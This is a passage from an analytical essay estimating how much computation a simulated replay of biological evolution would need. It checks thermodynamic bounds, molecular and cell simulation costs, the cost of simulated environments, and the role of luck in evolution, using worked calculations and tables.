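Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the machine keeps no record of the earlier value. The uncertainty about that value cannot vanish and must reappear in the surroundings as heat, which is why, as *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* explains, the computer must dissipate the energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid it, but neither brains nor ordinary computers work that way.

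The forecaster Ege Erdil used this limit to bound the computation of evolution, in a calculation that Ahuja and Schmidt describe. He treated the whole Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which is about the amount of sunlight the Earth absorbs. UBC's *useful numbers* puts absorbed sunlight at an average of 240 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Multiplying that by the planet's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres and the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives 3.9 × 10^24 joules.

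He began with a temperature of 3 kelvin, roughly that of empty space, at which erasing a bit takes only 3 × 10^-23 joules:

4 × 10^24 J ÷ 3 × 10^-23 J ≈ 10^47 erasures per year

Erdil then reduced this number for four reasons:

| Reason | Reduction in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use much more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
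| Most of Earth's energy contributes nothing to evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |
| All four together | 10 to 13 |

The reductions leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure is 10^36, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Taking the smallest reduction in each row gives an upper bound of 10^46 FLOP for the same period.

The energy budget and the temperature are well established, so the uncertainty in the bound comes mainly from the other three rows. Measurements of cells give some evidence about efficiency. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) calculates that translation, in which ribosomes read RNA and assemble matching proteins, uses about 26 times the energy required by a generalised version of the Landauer limit. The calculation leaves out some unavoidable energy use, so translation is closer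 to the limit than this figure implies. For synapses, the paper cites estimates of 10^5 to 10^8 times the limit.

Erdil's allowance of 10^4 to 10^5 is therefore cautious for synapses but too large for ribosomes, which are part of the non-neural computation that an energy bound should include. Replacing it with a factor of 26 raises his figure from 10^45 to about 10^48. The higher figure is better only if assembling proteins counts as part of the computation that produced intelligence.

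*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes an earlier post's claim that brains are close to the most energy-efficient computers that physics allows. One argument for that claim is that a working computer consists mostly of wiring, and sending signals along wires uses energy too. The dispute matters little for Erdil's purpose, because he needs to know how much energy brains use per bit, not whether a better design could use less.

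Other attempts to apply physical limits to life have also disagreed. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) checked an earlier calculation of the computational capacity of all life on Earth and arrived at "rather different numbers". The energy supply is well known, so such disagreements probably come from decisions about what to count. Ahuja and Schmidt run into this problem with Erdil's bound. They count neural activity as information processing, but are unsure whether to count the decay of dead organisms, extinction, and the loss of a gene from a population.

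### A bound that used months of sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human being. They assumed that a joule of energy in a human body produces more computation than an average joule of sunlight, much of which reflects off the planet or warms the air. If so, converting all of Earth's energy to computation at the human rate gives an upper bound. They reported upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy the brain uses and 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy in a person's food, both below Cotra's 10^41.

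These results do not follow from the inputs. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A reasonable figure for its computation is 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith, in *new report on how much computational power it takes to match*, considers more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks. A FLOP then takes 2 × 10^-14 joules. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years:

4 × 10^33 J ÷ 2 × 10^-14 J per FLOP = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

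That is more than three million times the published bound. A further reduction, like those Erdil made, could explain the gap. But the formulas in their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, only divide the energy in the system by the energy per FLOP.

Their best guesses, listed beside the upper bounds, suggest what went wrong. The next table shows the energy each best guess implies, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and 2,000 kilocalories of food a day.

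| Source of the conversion rate | Published best guess | Energy it implies | Result with a billion years of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 watts | 8.7 × 10^37 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 J | 2 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Food, 97 watts | 1.8 × 10^37 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 J | 4 × 10^46 FLOP |

Both best guesses imply the same amount of energy, equal to the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 10^7 seconds, or about four months. The figure for the Landauer limit also suggests a similarly short period, since its upper bound of 6 × 10^46 is close to the 10^47 erasures that Erdil calculated for a single year. Most likely, the calculation used 10^7 seconds instead of the 3 × 10^16 seconds in a billion years.

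Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that they might not have checked it fully. In another slip of the same kind, they advise readers who accept their method to adopt 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, but their results give 1.67 × 10^40 as the upper bound from food and 1.79 × 10^37 as the best guess. Their conclusion that energy limits bring the evolutionary estimate below Cotra's figure should be set aside.

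The corrected 2 × 10^47 is a reasonable upper limit on what nervous systems computed, if small brains get no more computation from a joule than human brains do. It is also very loose because it assumes that all sunlight powered brains. Applying Erdil's reduction of two to three orders of magnitude for wasted energy gives between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, close to his own answer. This agreement adds little support because both calculations use the same amount of sunlight and overlapping figures for energy efficiency. Erdil's assumptions imply between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, a range that includes the brain's 2 × 10^-14.

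### Simulating life from the atoms up

Meanderingmoose approached the problem from the cost of a simulation. If DNA is what evolves, the natural level at which to simulate evolution is the molecule, though he allows that whole cells might be enough or that quantum effects might matter. His estimate in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* multiplies five numbers:

| Factor | Value |
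|---|---|
| People | 10^10 |
| Atoms per person | 10^28 |
| Allowance for other life and the environment | 10^6 |
| Calculations per atom per second | 1 |
| Seconds of evolution | 10^16 |
| Product | 10^60 |

The post gives 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70 calculations, but its factors multiply to 10^44 atoms and 10^60 calculations. Ahuja and Schmidt noticed the wrong total and used 10^60. The corrected total exceeds Cotra's estimate by a factor of 10^19, rather than the stated factor of about 10^30.

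Ahuja and Schmidt call the allowance of a million arbitrary, but the weight of living things provides a check on it. Landenmark and colleagues put the Earth's biomass at about 2 × 10^12 tonnes. Living tissue is mostly water, which has 10^23 atoms per gram, so living things contain about 2 × 10^41 atoms. The estimate of 10^44 is 500 times larger. The 1.4 × 10^21 litres of water in seas, lakes and rivers contain about 10^47 atoms, which is 1,000 times more than the estimate. The allowance is therefore much larger than living things alone require, but much too small to cover the oceans as well.

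Assuming one calculation per atom per second is a much more serious error, and Meanderingmoose recognised that the figure was a significant underestimate. The standard method for simulating molecules, molecular dynamics, calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step must cover a very short time because atoms in a molecule vibrate with periods of around ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). If the steps are much longer than one or two femtoseconds, the program can't track the vibrations and its results soon become meaningless. So it needs about 10^15 steps for each second of simulated time.

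Each step involves many operations per atom. Water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, so roughly 400 atoms lie within one nanometre of any given atom. Counting each pair only once leaves 200 pairs per atom. With some 50 FLOP for the force between each pair, a step takes 10^4 FLOP per atom, and one second of simulated time takes:

10^4 FLOP × 10^15 steps = 10^19 FLOP per atom

At this rate, Meanderingmoose's total rises from 10^60 to 10^79 FLOP. Simulating only the atoms in living things for a billion years would take about 6 × 10^76 FLOP.

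Even this leaves out most of chemistry. Ordinary molecular dynamics treats the bonds within a molecule as permanent, so it cannot simulate an enzyme breaking a sugar apart or a cell joining bases into new DNA. Programs that can simulate these reactions use quantum mechanics to calculate how the electrons behave, which takes far more computation. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the computation needed for molecular simulation grows faster than the number of atoms. This is a serious problem for the quantum methods, but molecular dynamics largely avoids it by ignoring or approximating forces between distant atoms.

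### One small cell and one small worm

JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped down to fewer than 500 genes, is among the simplest cells that can grow and divide on their own in the laboratory. It is about 0.4 micrometres across, so it has roughly 3 billion atoms. At 10^19 FLOP per atom, simulating one second of its life would take 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt mention CHEOPS, a computing cluster at the University of Cologne, as a machine for molecular simulation. At its peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s, CHEOPS would need about ten million years to simulate that second. A machine ten thousand times faster would still need about a thousand years.

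Biologists who want to follow the cell through its whole life therefore don't simulate its atoms. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has built models that track which molecules the cell contains, where they are, and how often they react. The group takes the reaction rates from experiments instead of calculating them from the motion of atoms, and runs the models on graphics processors.

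Suppose that simulating one division cycle this way, about 100 minutes of the cell's life, takes a week on a processor running at 10^14 FLOP/s. That is roughly 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 10^16 FLOP for each simulated second. Molecular dynamics would take 2 × 10^32 FLOP, over twelve orders of magnitude more.

Even this less computationally demanding method is hopeless for simulating all the cells on Earth. The figures in the table are for 5 × 10^30 cells over a billion years, and they include only the atoms in living things.

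| Level of detail | FLOP per second of simulated time | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Every atom, by molecular dynamics | 2 × 10^60 | 6 × 10^76 |
| Every cell, at 10^16 FLOP per second of its life | 5 × 10^46 | 2 × 10^63 |
| Every cell, at one operation per second | 5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^47 |

Simulating the chemistry of every cell would thus take more computation than Meanderingmoose's estimate for atoms, because he allowed so little for each atom. The figure of 10^16 is an assumption suited to a tiny bacterium. Plant and animal cells are thousands of times larger and could take more, while many microbes in nature are nearly dormant and could take less. An error of a factor of a thousand either way would still leave the result far from the estimates for neurons.

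A model that takes its reaction rates from experiments works for the cell that biologists measured, but a mutation may produce an enzyme for which the model has no rate. Molecular and quantum simulations could in principle calculate the missing rate, which suggests that a faithful replay of evolution would need some of this computationally demanding detail. A programmer could instead invent a simpler chemistry with known rules, but the simulation would no longer replay evolution on Earth.

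Cotra's estimate allows 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode. A Hodgkin-Huxley model of the 302 neurons in the nematode *C. elegans* takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. The worm has about 1,000 cells, which weigh a millionth of a gram at the 10^-9 grams per cell that Landenmark and colleagues used for animals, and contain 10^17 atoms. Simulating those atoms would take 10^36 FLOP for each second of the worm's life. Replacing Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s with this figure would raise her total from 10^41 FLOP to 10^73.

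Existing simulations of the worm are near the low end of this range. The OpenWorm project, which has long aimed to build a digital *C. elegans*, combines electrical models of the neurons and muscles with a body made of simple mechanical particles. Such a simulation can show how nerve signals make a worm crawl, but not how the worm grew from an egg or how a mutation would change its nervous system. Simulating evolution would require some way to represent both.

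### Why a copy can take more than the original

A sealed glass of water at the same temperature as the room takes in no net energy, so an energy budget allows it no bit erasures. Yet simulating its atoms, about 2 × 10^25 of them, for one second by molecular dynamics would take 2 × 10^44 FLOP, two thousand times Cotra's estimate for the whole evolution of intelligence. The computer has to calculate every movement that happens in real water through the laws of physics, without any calculation.

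Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so Earth's energy budget might not be enough to simulate Earth. A computer that worked exactly at the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin and erased only 100 bits per FLOP would be far more efficient than any existing machine. It would still use about 2 × 10^58 joules to perform the 6 × 10^76 FLOP that the table gives for a simulation at the level of atoms, while the Earth absorbs 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years.

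The same distinction applies to much larger systems. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. These numbers are also a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately, and an ordinary computer might need far more. An upper limit on the computation nature has performed therefore doesn't limit how much computation a simulation of nature would need.

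If Erdil's allowances are right, 10^45 FLOP is therefore an upper limit on the computation life has performed, but a replay could still need more. For the limit to apply to a replay, someone would have to show that a program can reproduce everything in evolution that mattered for intelligence while using no more operations than the living things did. The programmer would have to know in advance which molecular events can be left out, and biologists cannot yet say which those are for the genes that build a brain.

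## The cost of simulating the environment

Even a simulation that leaves out molecules needs an environment for its animals. Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate omits the computation for this environment. Neurons fire in response to light, sound, smell and touch, so a program has to compute what reaches an animal's senses before it can compute what the neurons do. He gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. The computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the neural networks that choose the moves. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the objection, remarked that counting only the firing of neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody can know how the neurons will fire without computing what happens around them.

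Sempere doesn't claim to know how large the omission is. The worlds he mentions range from the video game Minecraft to a whole Earth simulated as precisely as weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere. Misha Yagudin, another reviewer, told him that if the environment adds 10% to the computation for neurons, the difference is within the precision of the estimate. Yagudin would find it concerning if the environment took as much computation as the neurons. He would consider the estimate a mistake if it took ten times as much, and a disaster if it took 10^10 times as much.

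Jennifer Lin made a similar criticism in a 2022 review of Cotra's report. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, a rerun of evolution needs a complex environment and a way to connect brains to it, which means simulating the relevant parts of bodies, such as eyes and limbs. Lin thinks virtual reality is already good enough that building such a world would not delay progress towards AI. Running it could still take a significant fraction of the total computation, though she does not estimate how much.

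The bodies would have to evolve too. *How Bodies Get Smarts*, from Wu Tsai Neuro, a neuroscience institute at Stanford, describes how Fei-Fei Li, Surya Ganguli and colleagues placed simple artificial animals called "unimals" in a simulated playground, where the animals developed new arms. When bodies change like this, the programmer can't work out the mechanics of one body in advance and reuse them for every candidate.

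### Why the environment might add little

Cotra had considered the problem and decided that she did not need a separate term for it. Supplying a large model with text, images or recorded video takes negligible computation compared with running it. She thought some abstract mathematical worlds might also take little computation to simulate and yet be rich enough to support very intelligent agents. She was less sure about worlds with complex physics or other creatures, but still expected the model to need more computation than its environment. At the time, programs that played video games used about as much computation as the games themselves. They were also far from perfect players, so a larger model could keep improving in the same game. If training required several agents, they could all be copies of one model.

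Sempere's own example supports her. Updating a Go board after a move takes perhaps a few thousand operations, while one pass through AlphaGo's move-choosing network takes a few billion, so the board accounts for about a millionth of the computation. Simulating Minecraft takes more computation, but running a large model can take more still. A network with 10^11 parameters that makes ten decisions a second uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about four times the 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s of the hardware recommended for the game.

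This reasoning applies to large models, but nearly all the brains in Cotra's evolutionary estimate are tiny. She assigns a nematode 10^4 FLOP/s, a fifty-millionth of what Minecraft requires. With the simple neuron model at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, a brain would need 5 × 10^8 neurons to match Minecraft's computation, which is more than a rat has and fewer than a crow has. Simulating a world as detailed as Minecraft would therefore add little to the computation for a human brain but would far exceed the computation for a worm's.

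Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best world for evolving intelligence would probably not resemble nature closely. Natural environments also reward fast instincts and sharp eyesight, while an engineer who wants abstract reasoning can design a world that rewards it. They note that researchers have already developed AI programs in very abstract environments, such as symbolic worlds for proving theorems and simple game tournaments. They agree that complete microphysical accuracy would be infeasible, but they see no good reason to require it.

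Evolution took place in the real world, so it did not need a simulated environment. Shulman and Bostrom reject the idea of avoiding one by giving simulated brains robot bodies that act in the real world, because robots are expensive and slow, and nobody knows how to build ones that survive and reproduce in the wild. Robots large enough to see would also have to act in real time. Important developments might then take millions of years to repeat, and adding more robots would not help much, because each generation has to wait for the one before it.

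Recorded data can replace a simulated world only up to a point, because a recording does not respond to what the learner does. Covering every response in advance would require recording what follows from each possible action in each possible situation. AlphaGo began by imitating human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero played against a copy of itself, so most of the difficulty of its environment came from another network and very little from the rules of Go. If the same holds for animals, much of the difficulty of their environment comes from the behaviour of other animals, whose neurons Cotra has already counted.

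### A budget for the surface of the Earth

One commenter who replied to Sempere worked backwards from the amount of computation that would make no difference. In Cotra's estimate, all the neurons alive at one moment perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Spending another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s on the environment would raise the total by 40%, which disappears when the answer is rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Spread over the Earth's surface, the budget for each square metre is:

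4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 m² ≈ 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per m²

The commenter rounded this to 10^10. A square ten metres on each side then gets 10^12 FLOP/s, which the commenter compared to a high-end graphics card. That is about right for double-precision calculations, but a good card can do almost a hundred times as many per second in the lower precision that games use.

This budget would allow quite detailed physics near the surface. Suppose the program divides the top metre of water in a ten-metre square into cubes one centimetre wide, which makes 10^8 cubes. If updating a cube takes 100 FLOP, and the program updates each one 100 times a second, the square uses the entire budget of 10^12 FLOP/s. That leaves no computation for the deeper water, and the ocean is nearly four kilometres deep on average. A nematode about a millimetre long would also be much smaller than one cube.

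To get more out of the available computation, the commenter suggested simulating a smaller planet with more habitable land and concentrating the computation where the animals are. The same 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would give each of 10^10 human-sized creatures 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic images, but would give each of 10^21 nematodes only 4,000 FLOP/s, less than Cotra allows for a nematode's brain. Giving every worm even a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise Cotra's total by seven orders of magnitude.

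The worms account for almost all the neural computation in Cotra's estimate, though the commenter doubted that they mattered much and preferred one card per human-sized creature. If the worms' evolution contributed to intelligence, they need surroundings in which a better brain helps a worm survive. Otherwise, the programmer can leave out both their brains and their world, and the budget should no longer start from 10^41 FLOP.

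### One copy of Minecraft, or 10^21

The 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s for Minecraft comes from the peak speeds of the recommended hardware, which Sempere lists as 38 billion FLOP/s for the processor and 467 billion for the graphics card. More than 90% of the capacity is therefore in the part that draws the image on the screen. Sempere notes that he doesn't know how much of either the game really uses. Running this hardware for Cotra's 10^16 seconds takes:

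5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 5 × 10^27 FLOP

The total then depends on how many copies the programmer runs:

| One copy for each | Copies | Total FLOP | Compared with Cotra's 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 1 | 5 × 10^27 | a twenty-trillionth |
| Human-sized creature | 10^10 | 5 × 10^37 | 1/2,000 |
| Square of 10 by 10 metres | 5 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^40 | a quarter |
| Square metre | 5 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^42 | 25 times |
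| Insect | 10^19 | 5 × 10^46 | 500,000 times |
| Nematode | 10^21 | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million times |

Ahuja and Schmidt use the figure for a single copy of Minecraft, so adding the environment leaves Cotra's estimate unchanged at 10^41 FLOP in their table of criticisms. Although a Minecraft world covers several times the area of the Earth, each copy of the program computes only the part near a player, which is about 400 metres across at a common setting. Covering the Earth with areas of that size would take about 3 × 10^9 copies and 1.6 × 10^37 FLOP. That is still thousands of times less than the neurons need, but the simulated world would be made of blocks a metre wide, which is too coarse to give a worm anything to interact with.

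Giving every nematode its own copy of the game would instead overestimate the computation needed, because most of the game's computation goes to images, which a worm doesn't need. *C. elegans* senses chemicals, temperature and touch. Suppose a program tracks 100 quantities around each worm, such as the concentration of a food chemical at nearby points, and updates them ten times a second at 10 FLOP each. That takes 10^4 FLOP/s, the same as simulating the worm's brain, so adding the environment only doubles the total. But this environment would contain only a few smooth gradients, with no soil grains to push through and no fungi to trap the worm, and nobody knows whether brains would keep improving in it.

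Ahuja and Schmidt's other figure for the environment, 4 × 10^29 FLOP, is based on an atmospheric model that ran on Japan's Earth Simulator supercomputer. They multiplied the machine's peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s by 10^16 seconds, as if it had to run for as long as evolution did, though they acknowledge that it would not. From the details they give, the model took about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate one day of weather, or 5 × 10^11 FLOP for each simulated second. Simulating the atmosphere for 10^16 seconds would therefore take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as one copy of Minecraft.

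### Boundaries, empty regions and other species

A simulation that divides the Earth into squares has to handle whatever crosses from one square to the next. One participant in the discussion of the budget found the division hard to accept for this reason and wondered whether the world could be a series of separate rooms instead. Weather models already handle boundaries by giving each processor a patch of the globe and having neighbouring processors exchange data about their edges. In a ten-metre square with centimetre cells, only 0.4% of the columns of water lie along an edge, so the exchange adds little computation.

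Exchanging data between processors slows the simulation down. With steps of one millisecond, 10^16 seconds of history takes 10^19 steps. If neighbouring processors need a microsecond to exchange data after each step, the run takes 10^13 seconds, or about 300,000 years, however many processors the programmer uses. Even a single simulated brain, advancing one step per cycle of a three-gigahertz chip, would need about a century. The commenter answered a similar point by calling the simulation a thought experiment about whether the computation would succeed, in which running time does not matter. That reply works for an estimate of total FLOP, but not for an estimate of the FLOP per second needed to finish in one year, like Shulman and Bostrom's. To finish in a year, the simulation would have to split history into parts that can run separately, or skip most of it.

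Concentrating computation where the animals are makes it hard to keep the simulated world consistent. Minecraft saves computation this way, and its crops stop growing when every player is far away. Such inconsistencies could distort evolution. A bird that hides seeds in autumn benefits from a good memory only if the seeds are still there in winter, apart from those other animals have eaten. If the program fills abandoned places with random contents when an animal returns, remembering has no advantage. The program could save the contents instead, but one snapshot of the top metre of the Earth's surface, in centimetre cubes at ten bytes each, would take about 5 × 10^21 bytes, and the program would still have to work out what changed while the animals were away. Places without animals are also rare, since the Earth has two million nematodes per square metre.

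Other species are harder to simulate than water or soil because they also evolve. Cotra's suggestion that all agents can be copies of one model suits a game like Go, where both sides need the same skill. A fox and a rabbit need different skills, and each becomes a harder problem for the other as it improves, so the program has to run variation and selection in both species. Cotra's total should already include the neurons of foxes and rabbits, but everything that plants, fungi, bacteria and immune systems do without neurons counts as part of the environment.

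Simulating every bacterium could alone exceed the 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s set aside for the environment, since even one operation per second for each cell on Earth comes to more than a million times that amount. A programmer could instead track the density of each kind of bacterium. This would take much less computation, but the bacteria could then change only in ways the programmer had provided for.

### The smallest world that would be enough

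Sempere proposed replacing these guesses with an estimate by defining the least detailed world in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligent life, then calculating the computation needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the definition and 5 on the calculation, and gave up on both. They could not tell how computation would grow when a program had to handle far more interactions than present simulations do. The definition was difficult because it involves several choices that evolutionary biology does not settle.

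They discuss the simulation's grain, or level of detail, more than any other choice. They considered simulating only what humans, or the human ancestor with the keenest senses, could detect. This would remove a great deal of detail, because no animal perceives individual molecules. But microorganisms can influence the evolution of intelligence without being visible. They cause disease, rot food and produce oxygen, and a world limited to what animals perceive would have to include these effects without simulating the organisms that cause them.

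Simulating a smaller area makes selection less effective, because a smaller world holds smaller populations, in which chance can outweigh a slight advantage. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection reliably favours a mutation only if its advantage is larger than about 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. With N = 100 the threshold is 0.5%, so a mutation that improves an animal's chances by 0.1% spreads or disappears mostly by luck. With N = 10,000 the threshold is 0.005%, and selection can favour the same mutation. If brains improved through many tiny advantages, shrinking the world by a factor of a hundred to save computation could prevent the improvement.

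The time span a simulation must cover depends on which species it starts with. Starting with the first neurons means simulating hundreds of millions of years of changing climates and ecosystems. Starting with apes takes only a few million years, but the programmer has to supply an ape and everything it eats. Leaving out a species reduces the computation needed, but also removes any evolutionary pressure it put on other species. Nobody has a list of the species that were necessary for intelligent animals to evolve on Earth.

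Ahuja and Schmidt had another reason for stopping. The evolutionary estimate is attractive because it relies on something that actually happened. Once the programmer shrinks the planet, reduces the populations and removes most of the species, the estimate depends on speculation about what evolution could have produced with less. The result might be a better guide to how much computation engineers will need, but it would no longer be an upper limit.

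In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) and a later essay, "Environmental Complexity and the Evolution of Cognition", the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with environmental complexity. By complexity he means variety, so an environment is complex in some respect if it can be in many different states. On his theory, the features of an environment that matter are those that vary in ways that affect the organism and that it can detect.

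A small calculation shows why. Suppose that food is under stones on a fraction p of days and in the trees on the other days, and an animal can search only one place a day. An animal that always looks in the likelier place finds food with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Another animal has a brain that reads a cue, such as the humidity, and predicts the right place with probability a. The brain needs energy, which costs the animal a fraction c of a day's food. The brain pays for itself when:

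a − c > max(p, 1 − p)

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.05, selection favors the brain if p is between 0.15 and 0.85. If food is under stones on 95% of days, selection removes the brain, no matter how realistically the stones are simulated. If humidity predicts nothing, a falls to 0.5 and the brain again gives no advantage.

Godfrey-Smith's theory therefore gives some support to each side. It suggests that intelligence is unlikely to evolve in very bare worlds, where a fixed habit does as well as a brain. But it does not require detailed physics. A random number generator can vary where food appears with very little computation, while simulating every eddy in a pond would not favour intelligence if the fish always did best by swimming towards the light. The variety needed to favour general intelligence probably has to be richer than food under stones or in trees, and much of it may come from other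 animals. A programmer would also have to keep adding new kinds of variety as the animals mastered the old ones. Experiments with artificial life could test whether simulated worlds can keep providing such variety.

### What simulated worlds cost now

Simulating bodies has become much faster since programmers moved physics engines, the programs that calculate how objects move and collide, onto graphics processors (GPUs), which can run thousands of simulations at once. Genesis, an engine released in December 2024, simulated a robot arm 430,000 times faster than real time on one consumer GPU, according to its developers. The GPU peaks at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so each simulated second took at most 2 × 10^8 FLOP. Critics objected that the arm hardly moved during most of the test, so a body in constant motion could plausibly take a hundred times more computation. MuJoCo Playground, which Google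 DeepMind and several universities released in 2025, can train the control program of a simulated robot in minutes on one GPU.

If simulating a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating a body at 2 × 10^8 or even 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s adds at most 0.002% to the total. For a nematode, simulating the body takes at least 20,000 times as much computation as simulating the brain. A robot arm is very different from a worm, which is soft and moves through wet soil. But the arm's few rigid parts are easier to simulate than a soft body, so a figure based on the arm is unlikely to be much too high for a physically realistic worm.

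Some researchers now replace the physics simulation with a learned world model, a neural network trained on many recordings to predict what an observer will see after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. The world stays consistent for only a few minutes, and Genie 3's developers describe interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem. A simulation of evolution would need those interactions, in a world that stays consistent for much longer.

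Learned worlds also need a lot of computation. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a learned version of Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The learned version runs in real time on a single GPU. A data-centre GPU of that generation peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, 2,000 times the speed of the hardware recommended for the original game. Nobody has to write down the rules of a learned world, but it is least reliable in situations unlike the recordings it learned from, which evolving animals would keep encountering.

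Weather models give the best evidence on simulating a whole planet. In 2025, a team using the German climate model ICON simulated the Earth's atmosphere, oceans and land, including the movement of carbon between them, in cells 1.25 kilometres wide. With 20,480 of the combined processors in the JUPITER supercomputer, it covered about 146 days of simulated time per day. At a peak of 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s in double precision for each GPU, a simulated second took at most:

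20,480 × 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s ÷ 146 ≈ 5 × 10^15 FLOP

That is about 10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth, a billionth of the commenter's budget. Learned weather models need even less. Google reported in 2025 that its WeatherNext 2 model produces a forecast in under a minute on one of the company's own chips. If the forecast covers fifteen days and the chip performs 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, this is at most 2 × 10^10 FLOP per simulated second. However, WeatherNext 2's cells are about twenty times wider than ICON's, and it was trained on records of recent decades, so it may not reliably predict the weather of a planet with different continents and a different atmosphere.

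Multiplying each of these by Cotra's 10^16 seconds gives the following totals. Apart from the number of copies, they are based on peak hardware speeds, so the programs performed fewer operations than those speeds imply.

| Simulated world | FLOP per simulated second of one copy | Copies | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned global weather | 2 × 10^10 | 1 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Physical Earth system in 1.25-kilometre cells | 5 × 10^15 | 1 | 5 × 10^31 |
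| Learned view of a world for every human-sized creature | 10^15 | 10^10 | 10^41 |
| Physics-engine body for every nematode | 2 × 10^8 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^45 |

Simulating air and water takes a lot of computation only in fine detail. Halving the width of a weather model's cells quadruples their number and halves the time step, so the computation rises by a factor of eight, or sixteen if the layers also become half as thick. Narrowing the cells from 1.25 kilometres to one metre multiplies the computation by 1,250^3, or about 2 × 10^9, even if the layers stay the same. Simulating metre-scale weather for the whole of evolution would therefore take 10^41 FLOP, about as much as Cotra's estimate for neurons, which is concerning on Yagudin's scale. Centimetre-scale weather would take a million times more.

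For a best guess, simulating the world in as much detail as each animal can sense seems more reasonable than either extreme, and it would keep the total within about a factor of ten of 10^41 FLOP. An upper bound has to allow for the possibility that small animals need physically realistic bodies and surroundings. Simulating a body for every worm raises the bound to at least 10^45 FLOP, not including the soil the worms crawl through.

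## How much luck evolution on Earth may have needed

The totals so far cover one run of evolution and assume that it succeeds. Earth's run did succeed, but if it had failed, nobody would have been here to observe it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. If most runs fail, the computation for a single run is not enough to produce intelligence reliably.

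Shulman and Bostrom use two scenarios to describe the problem. In Non-hard Intelligence, the "non-hard" premise of their evolutionary argument is true, and most planets with life develop human-level minds. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops such minds. In both scenarios, every civilization finds that evolution produced its ancestors, so it cannot tell from its own existence which scenario is true.

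Most products of evolution don't raise this difficulty. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is evidence that sonar is fairly easy to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because any planet with people on it has intelligence, however hard it is to evolve.

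If runs are independent and each takes C FLOP and succeeds with probability p, the expected total needed for one success is C/p. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^42 if one run in ten succeeds, 10^47 if one in a million does, and 10^1041 in Hard Intelligence. When p is small, there is a 37% chance that 1/p runs all fail, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p runs.

The average computation across the two scenarios is useless for planning. Someone who is 99% sure of Non-hard Intelligence would still calculate an expected requirement of 10^1039 FLOP, nearly all of it from the remaining 1%. The probability of each scenario is more useful, but it depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence.

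### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Each person knows the set-up but can't see the others. One person learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

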